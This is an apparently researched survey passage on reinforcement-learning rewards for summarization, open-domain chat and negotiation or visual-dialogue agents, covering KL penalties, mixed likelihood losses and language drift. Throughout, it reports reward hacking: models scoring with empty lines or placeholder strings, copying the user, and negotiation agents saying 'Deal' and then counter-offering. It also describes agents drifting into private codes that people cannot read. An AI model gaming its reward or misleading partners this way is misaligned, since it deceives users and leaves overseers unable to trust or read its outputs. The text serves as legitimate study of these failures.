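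Celikyilmaz and colleagues divided each article among several encoders that exchange information. They rewarded each sentence for the ROUGE it added to the summary so far, so a sentence that repeated earlier content received little reward. Their best mixed model reached a ROUGE-1 of 41.69, above the reward-only record of 41.16, although the two teams prepared the dataset differently. Its ROUGE-L was lower, at 37.92 compared with 39.08. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cited the 2017 ratings as evidence that the reward-only model's higher ROUGE-L had not made its summaries better.

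Kryściński's team, which included Paulus and Socher, kept $\gamma$ at 0.9984 and tried to reduce copying. In their model with an added language model, the share of four-word sequences not found in the article fell from 33.6% to 26.3% when they trained on the mixed loss with a ROUGE reward, and rose to 46.9% when they added a reward for new three-word sequences. Raters gave this last model 6.35 for readability, compared with 6.76 for an earlier summarizer trained without rewards. The models differ in other ways too, but keeping the original likelihood weight clearly did not guarantee that a model trained with a different reward would stay as readable as its competitors.

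Later summarizers built on pretrained language models also used the mixed loss. *Pretraining-Based Natural Language Generation for Text Summarization* (2019) combines likelihood with a ROUGE-L reward, again to balance the ROUGE score against readability.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from human judgments. Cao (2021), in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency*, describes the procedure. People chose the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post, and a reward model learned to give the preferred summary a higher score. Reinforcement learning then maximized

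$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the learned reward, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy from supervised training. Averaged over the model's own summaries, the second term is a KL penalty. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for the supervised model.

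The KL penalty serves the same purpose as the likelihood term in Paulus and colleagues' objective, but it penalizes bad text much more heavily. Suppose the model ends a summary with ten words of fragments and gives each a probability of 0.5, while the frozen model gives each a probability of 0.01. The logarithm of the ratio is $10\ln 50\approx39$. Even with $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty is about 2, which a ROUGE reward could not offset because ROUGE cannot exceed 1.

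By 2026, a KL penalty had become usual when training with learned rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, and calls the KL penalty the typical safeguard. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) treats the learned reward minus a KL penalty as the standard objective for summarization. *SumRank* (2026) applies the same kind of penalty to a model that summarizes long documents so that a search system can rank them. According to the paper, the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of outputs.

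The kind of failure seen in the Button summary also occurs with learned rewards. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), a model trained to summarize court rulings quickly learned to earn high rewards with empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings, as its divergence from the original model rose sharply. The researchers responded by rescaling the reward to start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

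ROUGE is still used as a reward, now usually alongside other measures. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) combines the average of three ROUGE scores with rewards for keywords, images and length, partly to avoid the cost and instability of learned reward models. *SUMMA* (2025) rewards summaries of advertisements for resembling human references in wording and meaning, and lowers the reward for meaning if a summary is longer than its reference. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards matching topics and suitable length instead of ROUGE, and adds a KL penalty. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance, and adjusts the scores during training to keep the four in balance.

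Image captioning research also still uses the weighted sum of likelihood and self-critical losses. *MGRL-RSCC* (2026) uses it to train a model that describes changes between two aerial or satellite images of the same place. The likelihood term is meant to keep training stable, which was also Google's reason for using one in 2016.

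## Scoring replies by their likelihood in open-domain chat

Machine translations and summaries can be scored against a human reference. A reference is much less useful in open-domain chat, or conversation without a set task, because there is rarely one right reply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) let two copies of a chat model talk to each other and scored every reply with hand-written formulas. The model had first learned to chat from human text by maximum likelihood. The last stage of training had no likelihood loss and used likelihood only in the reward, where frozen models scored how probable each new reply was.

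### Dull replies and loops

Chat models trained to maximize likelihood tended to give the same safe answers to everything. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained one on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and asked it "How old are you?" Its top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per word. "I'm fine" came next at −1.06, and "Twenty-five" scored only −1.64. "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the training sentences, but four stock phrases of this kind made up 32% of the model's replies.

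This can happen even if the model has learned the data perfectly. Suppose 10% of people say "I don't know" when asked their age, and the other 90% are spread evenly over 60 ages, at 1.5% each. A search for the most probable reply then returns "I don't know". Sampling would avoid this by adding noise, but in 2015 Li and colleagues wanted a better objective.

They chose mutual information, which measures how much more probable a reply $T$ is after the message $S$ than it is in general. With a weight $\lambda$ on the penalty for generic replies, Bayes' theorem gives two forms of the score:

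$$\log p(T\mid S)-\lambda\log p(T)=(1-\lambda)\log p(T\mid S)+\lambda\log p(S\mid T)-\lambda\log p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A backward model, trained to predict the message from the reply, estimates $p(S\mid T)$. "I don't know" could answer thousands of messages, so the model gives none of them a high probability, whereas "Twenty-five" makes a question about age more likely.

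The team used these scores only to choose replies and left the training unchanged. The form on the left penalizes fluent language as well as generic language, which led to ungrammatical replies, so they applied its penalty only to the first few words. The form on the right can score only complete replies, so they had the ordinary model produce a long list of candidates and then reranked them. Reranking doesn't help much if all the candidates are dull. On Twitter conversations, judges preferred the reranked replies to the ordinary ones by a small but statistically significant margin, though they had been told to favour specific replies.

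Reranking also didn't prevent loops. In one conversation between two copies of the reranked model, both were soon just repeating "See you later." Likelihood training scores each reply separately, so it doesn't penalize a reply that leaves the other speaker with nothing to say.

### From subtitles to simulated conversations

In 2016, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to take later turns into account. They chose policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE, over Q-learning because they wanted to keep what the model had already learned. A Q-learning network estimates the future reward for each action, while a likelihood-trained decoder outputs scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. These scores can differ from expected rewards by orders of magnitude, so they are a poor starting point for Q-learning. A policy-gradient method also uses the scores as probabilities,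 so it can start from a model that already writes plausible replies. Bahdanau and colleagues avoided the same conflict by estimating rewards with a separate network.

The first of three training stages was ordinary likelihood training on about 80 million subtitle pairs, with two lines as the input and the next line as the target.

In the second stage, the researchers tried to make replies less dull by training the model to write ones with high mutual information, the score they had previously used for reranking. If the simulations had started from the likelihood model, most samples would have been generic, and the reward would have been applied to replies with little variety. The training borrowed MIXER's curriculum, with a likelihood loss on a prefix that shrank to nothing. The baseline was a network trained to predict the reward from the message and the generated reply. This is a slightly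 odd choice, because a baseline that depends on the sampled reply can bias the gradient, and perfect predictions would eliminate the update entirely.

In the third stage, one copy of the model received a message from the dataset and replied to it, the other copy answered that reply, and so on. The researchers again used a curriculum, but over whole turns, starting with two simulated turns and working up to five. The model generated five candidates at each turn, so five turns allow $5^5=3{,}125$ different conversations. To get good openings, the researchers took 10 million messages and kept the 0.8 million least likely to elicit "I don't know what you are talking about".

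If $a_i$ is the reply at turn $i$, $c_i$ the two turns before it and $R_j$ the reward at turn $j$, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla J\approx\sum_i\nabla\log p_\theta(a_i\mid c_i)\,\sum_{j}R_j$$

A reply therefore gets credit for the good turns that follow it, which likelihood training can't provide. It also gets credit for the rest of the conversation, including turns it had no influence on. Captioning researchers had criticized the same crude credit assignment in MIXER, but here it applies to whole turns.

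### Three rewards

The first reward measures how easy a reply is to answer. The researchers wrote a list $D$ of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and computed how likely the frozen likelihood model was to give them after the reply $a$:

$$r_1=-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{s\in D}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p_{\text{frozen}}(s\mid a)$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of words in the dull response $s$. If those words have an average log-probability of −1 after one reply and −2.5 after another, the rewards are 1 and 2.5. The list has only eight responses, but the researchers expected a model that avoids them to avoid similar ones too.

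The second reward is for new information. It compares the encoder's representations, $h$ and $h'$, of two consecutive turns by the same speaker:

$$r_2=-\log\cos(h,h')$$

Two identical turns have a cosine of 1 and get a reward of 0. The reward is 0.05 at a cosine of 0.95 and 0.69 at a cosine of 0.5. The formula is undefined for a cosine of zero or below, and the paper doesn't explain how those cases are handled.

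The third reward, coherence, is where likelihood comes in. If $c$ stands for the two previous turns and $q$ for the more recent of them, then

$$r_3=\frac{1}{N_a}\log p_{\text{frozen}}(a\mid c)+\frac{1}{N_q}\log p_{\text{backward}}(q\mid a)$$

The first half is the log-probability of the reply given the history, and the second half is the log-probability of the previous turn given the reply. Each is averaged over the words in the turn being predicted. The total reward is $0.25\,r_1+0.25\,r_2+0.5\,r_3$.

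Li and colleagues added the coherence term to block replies that earn high rewards but are ungrammatical or don't fit the conversation. Paulus and colleagues later used their likelihood loss for much the same purpose, but they computed it on human text. The coherence reward is computed on the model's own sentences, so it penalizes nonsense directly.

However, the first half of the reward favours the replies that the researchers wanted to get rid of. With the 2015 scores, "I don't know" beats "Twenty-five" by 0.85 per word, or about 0.43 after weighting, and the rest of the reward has to make up the difference. A KL penalty has less of this bias because it also depends on how probable the reply is under the model in training. *Flow of Spans* (2026) combines language-model likelihood with a learned preference score because highly probable text is often repetitive and generic.

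Averaging over words also means that a single mistake lowers the reward only slightly. A word with a probability of 0.0001 has a log-probability of −9.2, but in a ten-word reply it lowers the total reward by only about 0.46. A reply could offset that loss by being easier to answer or less like the speaker's previous turn.

### Longer conversations, similar single replies

The researchers simulated conversations from 1,000 test messages and counted the turns in each, with a limit of fewer than eight. A conversation ended when a speaker gave a dull response or when two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. To measure diversity, they divided the number of distinct words, or distinct pairs of neighbouring words, by the total number of words generated.

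| Model | Turns | Distinct words | Distinct pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 1.17 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 1.44 |
| Reward training | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 1.28 |

The model trained with rewards produced the longest and most varied conversations. Its BLEU score was lower than the mutual-information model's, which didn't surprise the researchers because it wasn't trained to predict the human reply.

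They also asked crowdsourced judges to compare reward training with the mutual-information model. Three judges assessed each of 500 replies and 200 five-turn conversations.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a whole conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

If each of the 500 replies counts once, the first row amounts to 200 wins and 180 losses, a gap that could easily be chance. The gaps in the other two rows are far too large for that. So the judges didn't find the reward-trained model's individual replies noticeably better, but they clearly preferred its conversations. The sample replies suggest one reason. When asked its age, the mutual-information model answered "I'm 16", while the reward-trained model added "why are you asking?"

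These results don't show which part of the training helped. The mutual-information model in the diversity test and the sample conversations was the 2015 reranker. The paper has no results for the model after the second stage, so the simulated conversations may account for only part of the improvement. The team also didn't train a version without the coherence reward. They had a good reason to include it, but they didn't measure whether it kept the language grammatical.

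### What the rewards missed

The turn count is weak evidence of better conversation because it measures nearly the same things as the reward. In the test, a conversation ends when a speaker gives a dull response, again defined by a list of eight phrases, and the first reward discourages replies that provoke such responses. A conversation also ends when a speaker repeats itself, which the second reward penalizes. A model could get better at avoiding both without becoming more interesting to talk to. The judges' verdict on whole conversations is better evidence, but they only read exchanges between two copies of a model and never talked to it themselves.

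Some conversations also fell into longer loops. In one, a speaker gives the name Daniel, the other asks Daniel's age, and the first answers "Twelve" and asks for the other's name. The other speaker is also a twelve-year-old called Daniel, and the same three lines go back and forth indefinitely. Neither speaker repeats the previous turn, so the information reward doesn't detect the loop. Every line is easy to answer and fits the one before it, so the loop probably scores well on all three rewards. It would also pass the test for repetition and run to the turn limit. Li and colleagues attributed the loops to the model receiving only the last two turns. They also found that the model sometimes drifted off topic, and described a trade-off between staying relevant and avoiding repetition.

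More broadly, they conceded that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that rewards should ideally come from people. In his dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Jiwei Li says this motivated his next project, which used adversarial training to learn the reward. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) did use human judgments in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*. Their system learned from crowdsourced labels and conversations with real users to choose among replies from 22 separate programs. Its best version averaged 14.5 to 16 turns per conversation with users, but this isn't comparable with the 4.48 turns averaged by two copies of a model talking to each other under a length limit.

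Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, reimplemented the 2016 method for chat from a large Chinese forum. Raters found 39.3% of its replies irrelevant, senseless or ungrammatical, compared with 47.8% for a plain likelihood-trained encoder-decoder, but a likelihood-trained model with a more elaborate architecture did better than both, at 34.9%. The reward-trained model's conversations averaged 4.36 turns with a copy of itself and 4.54 with people, and those between copies quickly fell into loops. The reimplementation was a baseline for a competing method, so it may not have been tuned as well as possible.

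Xu and colleagues protected the language differently, by applying reward training only to a small network that chooses the type of the next turn, such as a question or a change of topic. A separate generator writes the turn, and because its training was frozen, it could not drift away from human language. This can keep sentences well formed, but it doesn't guarantee that they are relevant. Conversations with people grew from 5.24 turns to 5.58, and the share of informative and interesting replies rose from 24.4% to 27.3%. But the share of bad replies also rose, from 27.9% to 34.1%, because the system changed the subject more often to keep the conversation going.

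### When the likelihood score becomes the target

In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used the backward half of the coherence reward as the only reward for a Transformer trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges. The reward rose steadily, but the model learned to repeat the user's sentence, since a copy makes the original very easy to guess. They suspected that Transformers are more prone to this than recurrent networks because they are more powerful. Reranking 16 samples by the same score worked well, and judges sometimes preferred the results to human replies. Reranking can choose only among replies that the likelihood-trained model already writes, whereas reward training can move the model toward any text that scores well. The forward half of the 2016 reward may have helped to prevent such copying, but nobody tested this.

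*Learning from Perturbations* (2021) reports that the mutual-information objective often fails to make replies more informative or engaging, and also suggests that the backward term may be a cause. Other automatic rewards for chat have had similar problems. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022), a chat model trained with several learned quality scores as rewards typically ended up copying the conversation so far or giving one fixed reply to everything. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), a model trained without a KL penalty exploited a reward for asking questions by asking one in every turn and always writing the maximum of 30 tokens.

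Loops between copies also occur in large language models, not only in the small networks of 2016. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) finds that many conversations between two language models become repetitive after some steps, and suggests training with a repetition penalty similar to the information reward. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates and found that copies of the same model settle into that model's characteristic style, whatever the topic. They also cite Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols, with a very small vocabulary.

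Researchers still use simulated conversations to reward replies for their later effects, as in *CollabLLM* (2025), which scores an assistant's reply by simulating the turns that might follow. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained a model to play the human user, for testing AI assistants. Like the 2016 model, it began with likelihood training on human conversations and then learned from simulated ones of up to five turns. The reward has a different structure, however:

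$$r=r_{\text{quality}}\,\big(r_{\text{coverage}}+r_{\text{naturalness}}+r_{\text{termination}}\big)$$

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats any of its earlier turns word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Repetition therefore cancels the whole reward, whereas in a weighted sum a repetitive reply could make up the loss on other terms. A check against all earlier turns would also have caught the loop about Daniel, once it had gone on long enough.

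The other terms reward the simulated user for conveying everything in its task, sounding like a real user and ending the conversation at the right time. A small classifier scores how natural the messages are. When Gul and colleagues kept this classifier fixed, the model reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. They therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the model's latest conversations. The finished simulator met all their criteria for task and naturalness in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier one.

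## Alternating supervised and reward updates in dialogue

Some conversations have an outcome that a program can score, such as the value of a deal or a correct guess. In 2017, two teams used such outcomes to reward dialogue agents, so they did not need the formulas for good replies that chat researchers had written in 2016. However, two agents can reach a good outcome in any shared language, not only English. Both teams therefore mixed human dialogue into the reward training. One alternated reward updates with likelihood updates, which dialogue researchers usually call supervised updates. The other used one kind of update for part of each conversation and the other kind for the rest.

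### A code invented without human language

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, began with a toy world that contained no human language. Each of its 64 "images" is an object with one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four styles. One agent sees the object, and the other has to report two of its attributes after asking two questions. The questioner can use only the symbols X, Y and Z, and the answerer only 1, 2, 3 and 4. The symbols have no meaning at the start. Both agents gain a point if the report is correct and lose a point if it is wrong.

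The agents quickly learned to play perfectly. X became a question about colour, Y about shape and Z about style. After X, the answer 1 meant purple and 4 meant red.

The reward did not favour this particular code. There are 6 ways to match the three questions with the three attributes, and 24 ways to match the four answers with the values of each attribute, so the agents could win every game with any of $6\times24^3=82{,}944$ codes. When the answerer had 64 or more symbols, it ignored the question and named the whole object with a single symbol, which made conversation unnecessary.

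Agents that start out in English have the same freedom. If both gradually swap the meanings of "hat" and "ball", they still agree on the same deals and earn the same rewards. Researchers call this movement away from human usage *language drift*, and it can happen even after a warm start. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarizes work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who pretrained agents to communicate in human language and then trained them on a reward that took no account of language. Without added constraints on syntax and meaning, the agents' messages drifted far from ordinary usage but stayed useful to the agents.

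### Negotiating with a frozen partner

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, asked pairs of crowdsourced workers to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) by exchanging messages. Each worker had private values for the items, totaling 10 points, and the values overlapped enough that the two workers could not both get everything they wanted. Both earned 0 points if they reported different deals or gave up, which they could do after ten turns. The team collected 5,808 dialogues, averaging 6.6 turns and 6.0 points per person.

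A recurrent network trained on these dialogues by likelihood wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. Lewis and colleagues then had it negotiate with a copy of itself and trained it with REINFORCE. The multiplier for the word at position $t$ in a dialogue of length $T$ was

$$\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu),\qquad \gamma=0.95$$

where $r$ is the agent's score and $\mu$ is the average score so far. If the average is 5 and the agent earns 8, its last words get a multiplier close to 3, while a word 50 positions earlier gets about 0.23. Human dialogues were about 50 words long, so the outcome had little effect on an agent's opening words.

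Only one of the two copies was updated during reinforcement learning. The other stayed frozen after supervised training because Lewis and colleagues had found that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". If the learning agent starts using "hat" for a ball, the frozen partner will still interpret it as a hat, so the two will report different deals and score nothing. The reward therefore favors keeping the ordinary meanings of words.

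After every four reward updates, the team also made one supervised update on 16 examples from the human dialogues. The human text's influence was greater than its share of the updates, because the learning rate was 0.5 for supervised updates and 0.1 for reward updates. The team capped both kinds of gradient at 1, so one supervised update could move the parameters by up to 0.5, and four reward updates by up to 0.4 in total.

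After 4,086 simulated negotiations, the model's perplexity on human test messages had risen from 5.47 to 5.86, meaning it predicted them slightly less well. Lewis and colleagues noted that this could reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. When the model ranked 2,083 human messages by probability, the average position of the message the person had actually sent improved slightly, from 521.8 to 517.6.

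Training with the reward clearly improved the agent's score against the supervised agent. The reward-trained agent averaged 7.1 points to its opponent's 4.2, whereas two supervised agents averaged 5.4 and 5.5 against each other. But the paper gives no figures for training without the supervised updates, or with both agents learning, so it does not show how much either precaution contributed.

### Results against people

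Lewis and colleagues state in their introduction that agents trained with reinforcement learning outperform supervised agents in negotiations with humans. Their results support this only when failed negotiations are excluded.

| Agent | Agent's points, all negotiations | Human's points, all negotiations | Agent's points, agreed deals | Human's points, agreed deals | Deals agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
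| Supervised | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Reward-trained | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Supervised, with rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward-trained, with rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 57.2% |

Both the game's rules and the training reward gave 0 points for a failed negotiation. Counting those zeros, reward training lowered the agent's score from 4.7 to 4.3. The agent gained 0.2 points per agreed deal but reached fewer deals, and at an agreement rate of 67.3% it would have needed about 7 points per deal to match its earlier score. The gap between the agent and its human opponents narrowed, because their score fell by 0.8 points and the agent's fell by 0.4.

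Rollouts let an agent plan without further training. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the one with the highest expected score. Only the supervised agent with rollouts beat the plain supervised agent over all negotiations. The abstract of *Deal or No Deal?*, including in the conference version, likewise credits a dramatic improvement to rollouts rather than to reward training.

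The frozen partner explains some of the difference between simulated and human opponents. The agents trained or decoded for reward often rephrased the same demand every turn. The supervised agent eventually gave in, but many people preferred to walk away with nothing. The agent that combined reward training with rollouts also tended to say "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human dialogues, these phrases usually came at the end of a negotiation, so Lewis and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to use them to help an offer succeed. Freezing the partner can preserve the meanings of words like "hat" and "ball" without preventing this kind of drift, in which "deal" is still ordinary English but no longer means that the speaker accepts.

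### Guessing a photograph

In the main experiment of Das and colleagues, the agents discussed real photographs in English. The answerer saw the photograph. The questioner saw only a caption, asked ten questions, and after each answer predicted the list of numbers with which an image-recognition network represents the photograph. If $d_t$ is the error of that prediction after round $t$, both agents received

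$$r_t=d_{t-1}-d_t$$

If the error goes from 10 to 8 and then to 9, the rewards are 2 and −1, so both agents receive a negative reward when an exchange misleads the questioner. The rewards over a whole conversation add up to the total reduction in error since the caption.

Both agents first trained by likelihood on the training portion of a collection of human conversations about 68,000 photographs. The team then trained them by likelihood on the first $K$ rounds of each conversation and by reward on the other $10-K$. $K$ started at 9 and fell by one every epoch until it reached 0. This schedule shifts the boundary between the two objectives as MIXER does, but by rounds instead of words. Like MIXER, it eventually stops using the human text, whereas the negotiation agents kept returning to human dialogue until the end of training.

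Das and colleagues tested the questioner by ranking about 9,500 photographs by their distance from its final prediction. Reward training raised the right photograph's percentile rank by more than three points. It also led the answerer to give fewer replies such as "I can't tell". People then read the conversations and tried to pick the right photograph out of 16. Its average rank in their guesses improved from 3.70 before reward training to 2.73 after, which the team took as evidence that the agents were still using English.

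Das and colleagues froze the questioner, the answerer or the prediction network, and each version guessed worse than the one in which all three learned. The game is fully cooperative, so the agents gain by adapting to each other, and the questioner learned to ask questions that the answerer was good at answering.

Another version kept a likelihood loss throughout. Its questioner was frozen, and its answerer trained on human answers and the game reward together, with weights of 1 and 10. The team tested how highly each answerer ranked the real human answer among 100 candidates. Reward training had improved this ranking only slightly in the other versions, but the mixed version did better than all of them and improved the best published average rank by 3%. Since the likelihood loss trains almost exactly this skill, the result mainly shows that the reward didn't interfere with it. The people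 who guessed photographs did not read this version's conversations.

### The same curriculum with worse English

Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, repeated the curriculum with a different architecture and found that the agents did drift from English. In one exchange, the question was "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the reply was "you couldn't be late teens, his". The researchers considered the task itself ill-posed, because a reward for exchanging information gives agents no incentive to follow the rules of English.

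They proposed using more partners instead of more human text. In one version, a questioner talked to one of three answerers, chosen at random for each batch of photographs. In another, an answerer talked to one of three questioners. A private code that works with one partner is of little use with the other two. Sixty-one people ranked four systems' conversations about 102 photographs from 1 (best) to 4.

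| Average rank | Supervised | One pair | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

The single pair did far worse than the others on every measure, while the agents with several partners did about as well as the supervised ones and kept the improvement at guessing. The two studies may not contradict each other, because Das and colleagues asked people only to identify a photograph, which a reader can do from the key words in a broken sentence.

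Fewer reward updates can't explain the whole benefit of having several partners. Each of the three interchangeable agents got only a third of the updates, so it had less opportunity to drift. But the single answerer with three questioners got all of its updates, and its grammar still ranked better than that of the answerer in the single pair (1.98 compared with 3.75). Fewer updates could still contribute, because partners that change slowly may act a little like frozen ones.

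### A reward for sounding human

Open-domain chat has no deal or photograph to score. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-written rewards of 2016 with a reward from a second network, the discriminator. Given a message and a reply, the discriminator estimates the probability that a person wrote the reply, and the chat model receives that probability as its reward. The discriminator keeps training on human replies and the chat model's latest replies, with five updates for each update of the chat model.

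When Li and colleagues trained on this reward alone, perplexity shot up within a few hours, even after a warm start. This happened even though the reward should prevent language drift, since an unnatural reply should be easy to detect. They attribute the collapse to a loss of signal. If the chat model gets worse for a few batches and the discriminator learns to recognize everything it writes, every reply gets nearly the same low reward and the baseline cancels it. The same thing happens to a model that starts from random parameters. The rewards show that the replies are bad but not what a good one would be, and random sampling will almost never find one.

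To solve this, Li and colleagues also trained the model on human replies as though each had received a reward of 1, which they recognized amounts to ordinary likelihood training. Their algorithm makes one reward update on the model's reply to a message, then one likelihood update on the human reply. They also proposed a version in which the discriminator scores the human reply and the model trains on it only if the score exceeds the baseline, so some human replies count more than others.

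Training in the other dialogue experiments required human text because the reward did not take language into account. Here, training broke down without human examples even though the reward depended on how humanlike the language was. The human replies gave the model good examples that it would almost never have sampled itself.

Crowdsourced judges preferred the new model's single replies to the mutual-information reranker's in 62% of cases and preferred the reranker's in 18%. The hand-written rewards had brought no clear gain in a similar comparison. For whole conversations the figures were 72% and 10%, about the same as with the hand-written rewards in 2016, so the learned reward mainly improved single replies. A separately trained evaluator could still distinguish the new model's dialogues from human ones with about 90% accuracy, compared with 95% for a likelihood model with greedy search.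 The method brought no clear improvement in translation, and the team suspected that it helps most where many different outputs are acceptable, as in chat.

### How much language a few supervised updates preserve

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) used the same negotiation task and trained a similar model, again with four reward updates for each supervised update. They compared it with a model that applies the reward to the choice of a code instead of to the choice of words. This model learns the code, which has ten variables with 20 possible values each, from the human dialogues without labels. Reward training changes only how the model chooses a code, and a frozen decoder turns the code into a sentence, so there are no supervised updates during this stage.

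| Model | Perplexity | Points | Deals agreed | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, supervised | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Word-level, after reward training | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Code-level, supervised | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Code-level, after reward training | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level agent doubled its score with only five different replies across all the test negotiations. It had learned that the simulated partner would give in if it insisted on "hat" and "ball" often enough. Lewis and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this stubbornness. Perplexity rose by 3.0, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment, although both used a four-to-one ratio of updates. The architecture and learning rates were different, and Zhao and colleagues selected models by their negotiating results, so the ratio alone evidently does not determine how much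 human language an agent retains.

The other task came from MultiWoz, a collection of customer-service dialogues about subjects such as train travel. The reward was the success rate, based on whether the system had provided everything the customer asked for. The word-level agent with the highest success rate used no supervised updates. Its success rate rose from 61% to 79%, but its perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11 and its BLEU fell from 18.9 to 1.4. It had learned to write strings of placeholders for train numbers, days and places, which satisfied the scoring script. One supervised update per 100 reward updates improved the language noticeably but limited the gain in reward.

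The code-level agent also reached 79%, with a perplexity of 5.22 and a BLEU of 12.8. Its BLEU was 19.1 before reward training, so even with a frozen decoder, the change in codes made its replies somewhat less similar to the human ones.

Zhao and colleagues also plotted the best reward that any checkpoint reached below a given perplexity. The plot addresses whether stopping reward training early would have preserved the language just as well, which the summarization experiments left open. Stopping early lost much of the reward for the word-level agents, because their reward and perplexity rose together. The code-level agents reached high rewards at a much lower perplexity.

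Two of the negotiation researchers, Yarats and Lewis (2017), had already compared reward-only training, alternating supervised and reward updates, and reward training of only the component that chooses what a message is meant to achieve, in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*. They concluded that training all the parameters on the reward produced high scores but poor language, while training only that component on it improved the strategy and kept the language human-like.

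### Proofs about drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the same conflict mathematically. They consider a single model that writes out its reasoning and gets a reward for a correct final answer. They define drift as a divergence from human language, averaged over prompts $x$:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

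They prove that reward training lets this quantity grow without limit, because the reward depends only on the answer, while supervised training keeps it below a finite bound. The bound exists because each text contributes a non-negative amount to the supervised loss. If the loss never exceeds $C$, and a text has probability $D$ in the training distribution, the model must give it a probability of at least $e^{-C/D}$. This keeps the text's probability above zero, but the guarantee is extremely weak. With $C=100$ and $D$ equal to one in a million, the minimum is $e^{-100{,}000{,}000}$. The bound is proved for purely supervised training, but the argument also applies to alternating updates as long as the supervised loss stays bounded.

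Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that readable reasoning may therefore reduce performance. This result depends largely on how they define drift. A model that always wrote the same clear and correct solution would have infinite drift, because it would give no probability to anything else a person might write. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that attaches correct answers to human-sounding but mistaken reasoning has changed what the reasoning means.

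When they repeated reward training from the same model on the same data, each run led to a different way of writing, as in the toy world of X, Y and Z.

### Language-model agents that stopped talking

Large pretrained models still need the older precautions. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to play a version of the game *Among Us*. Four crewmates carry out tasks while an imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, the players discuss who did it and vote to eject a suspect. Crewmates earned reward for winning and for sending messages that made the others more certain of the imposter's identity.

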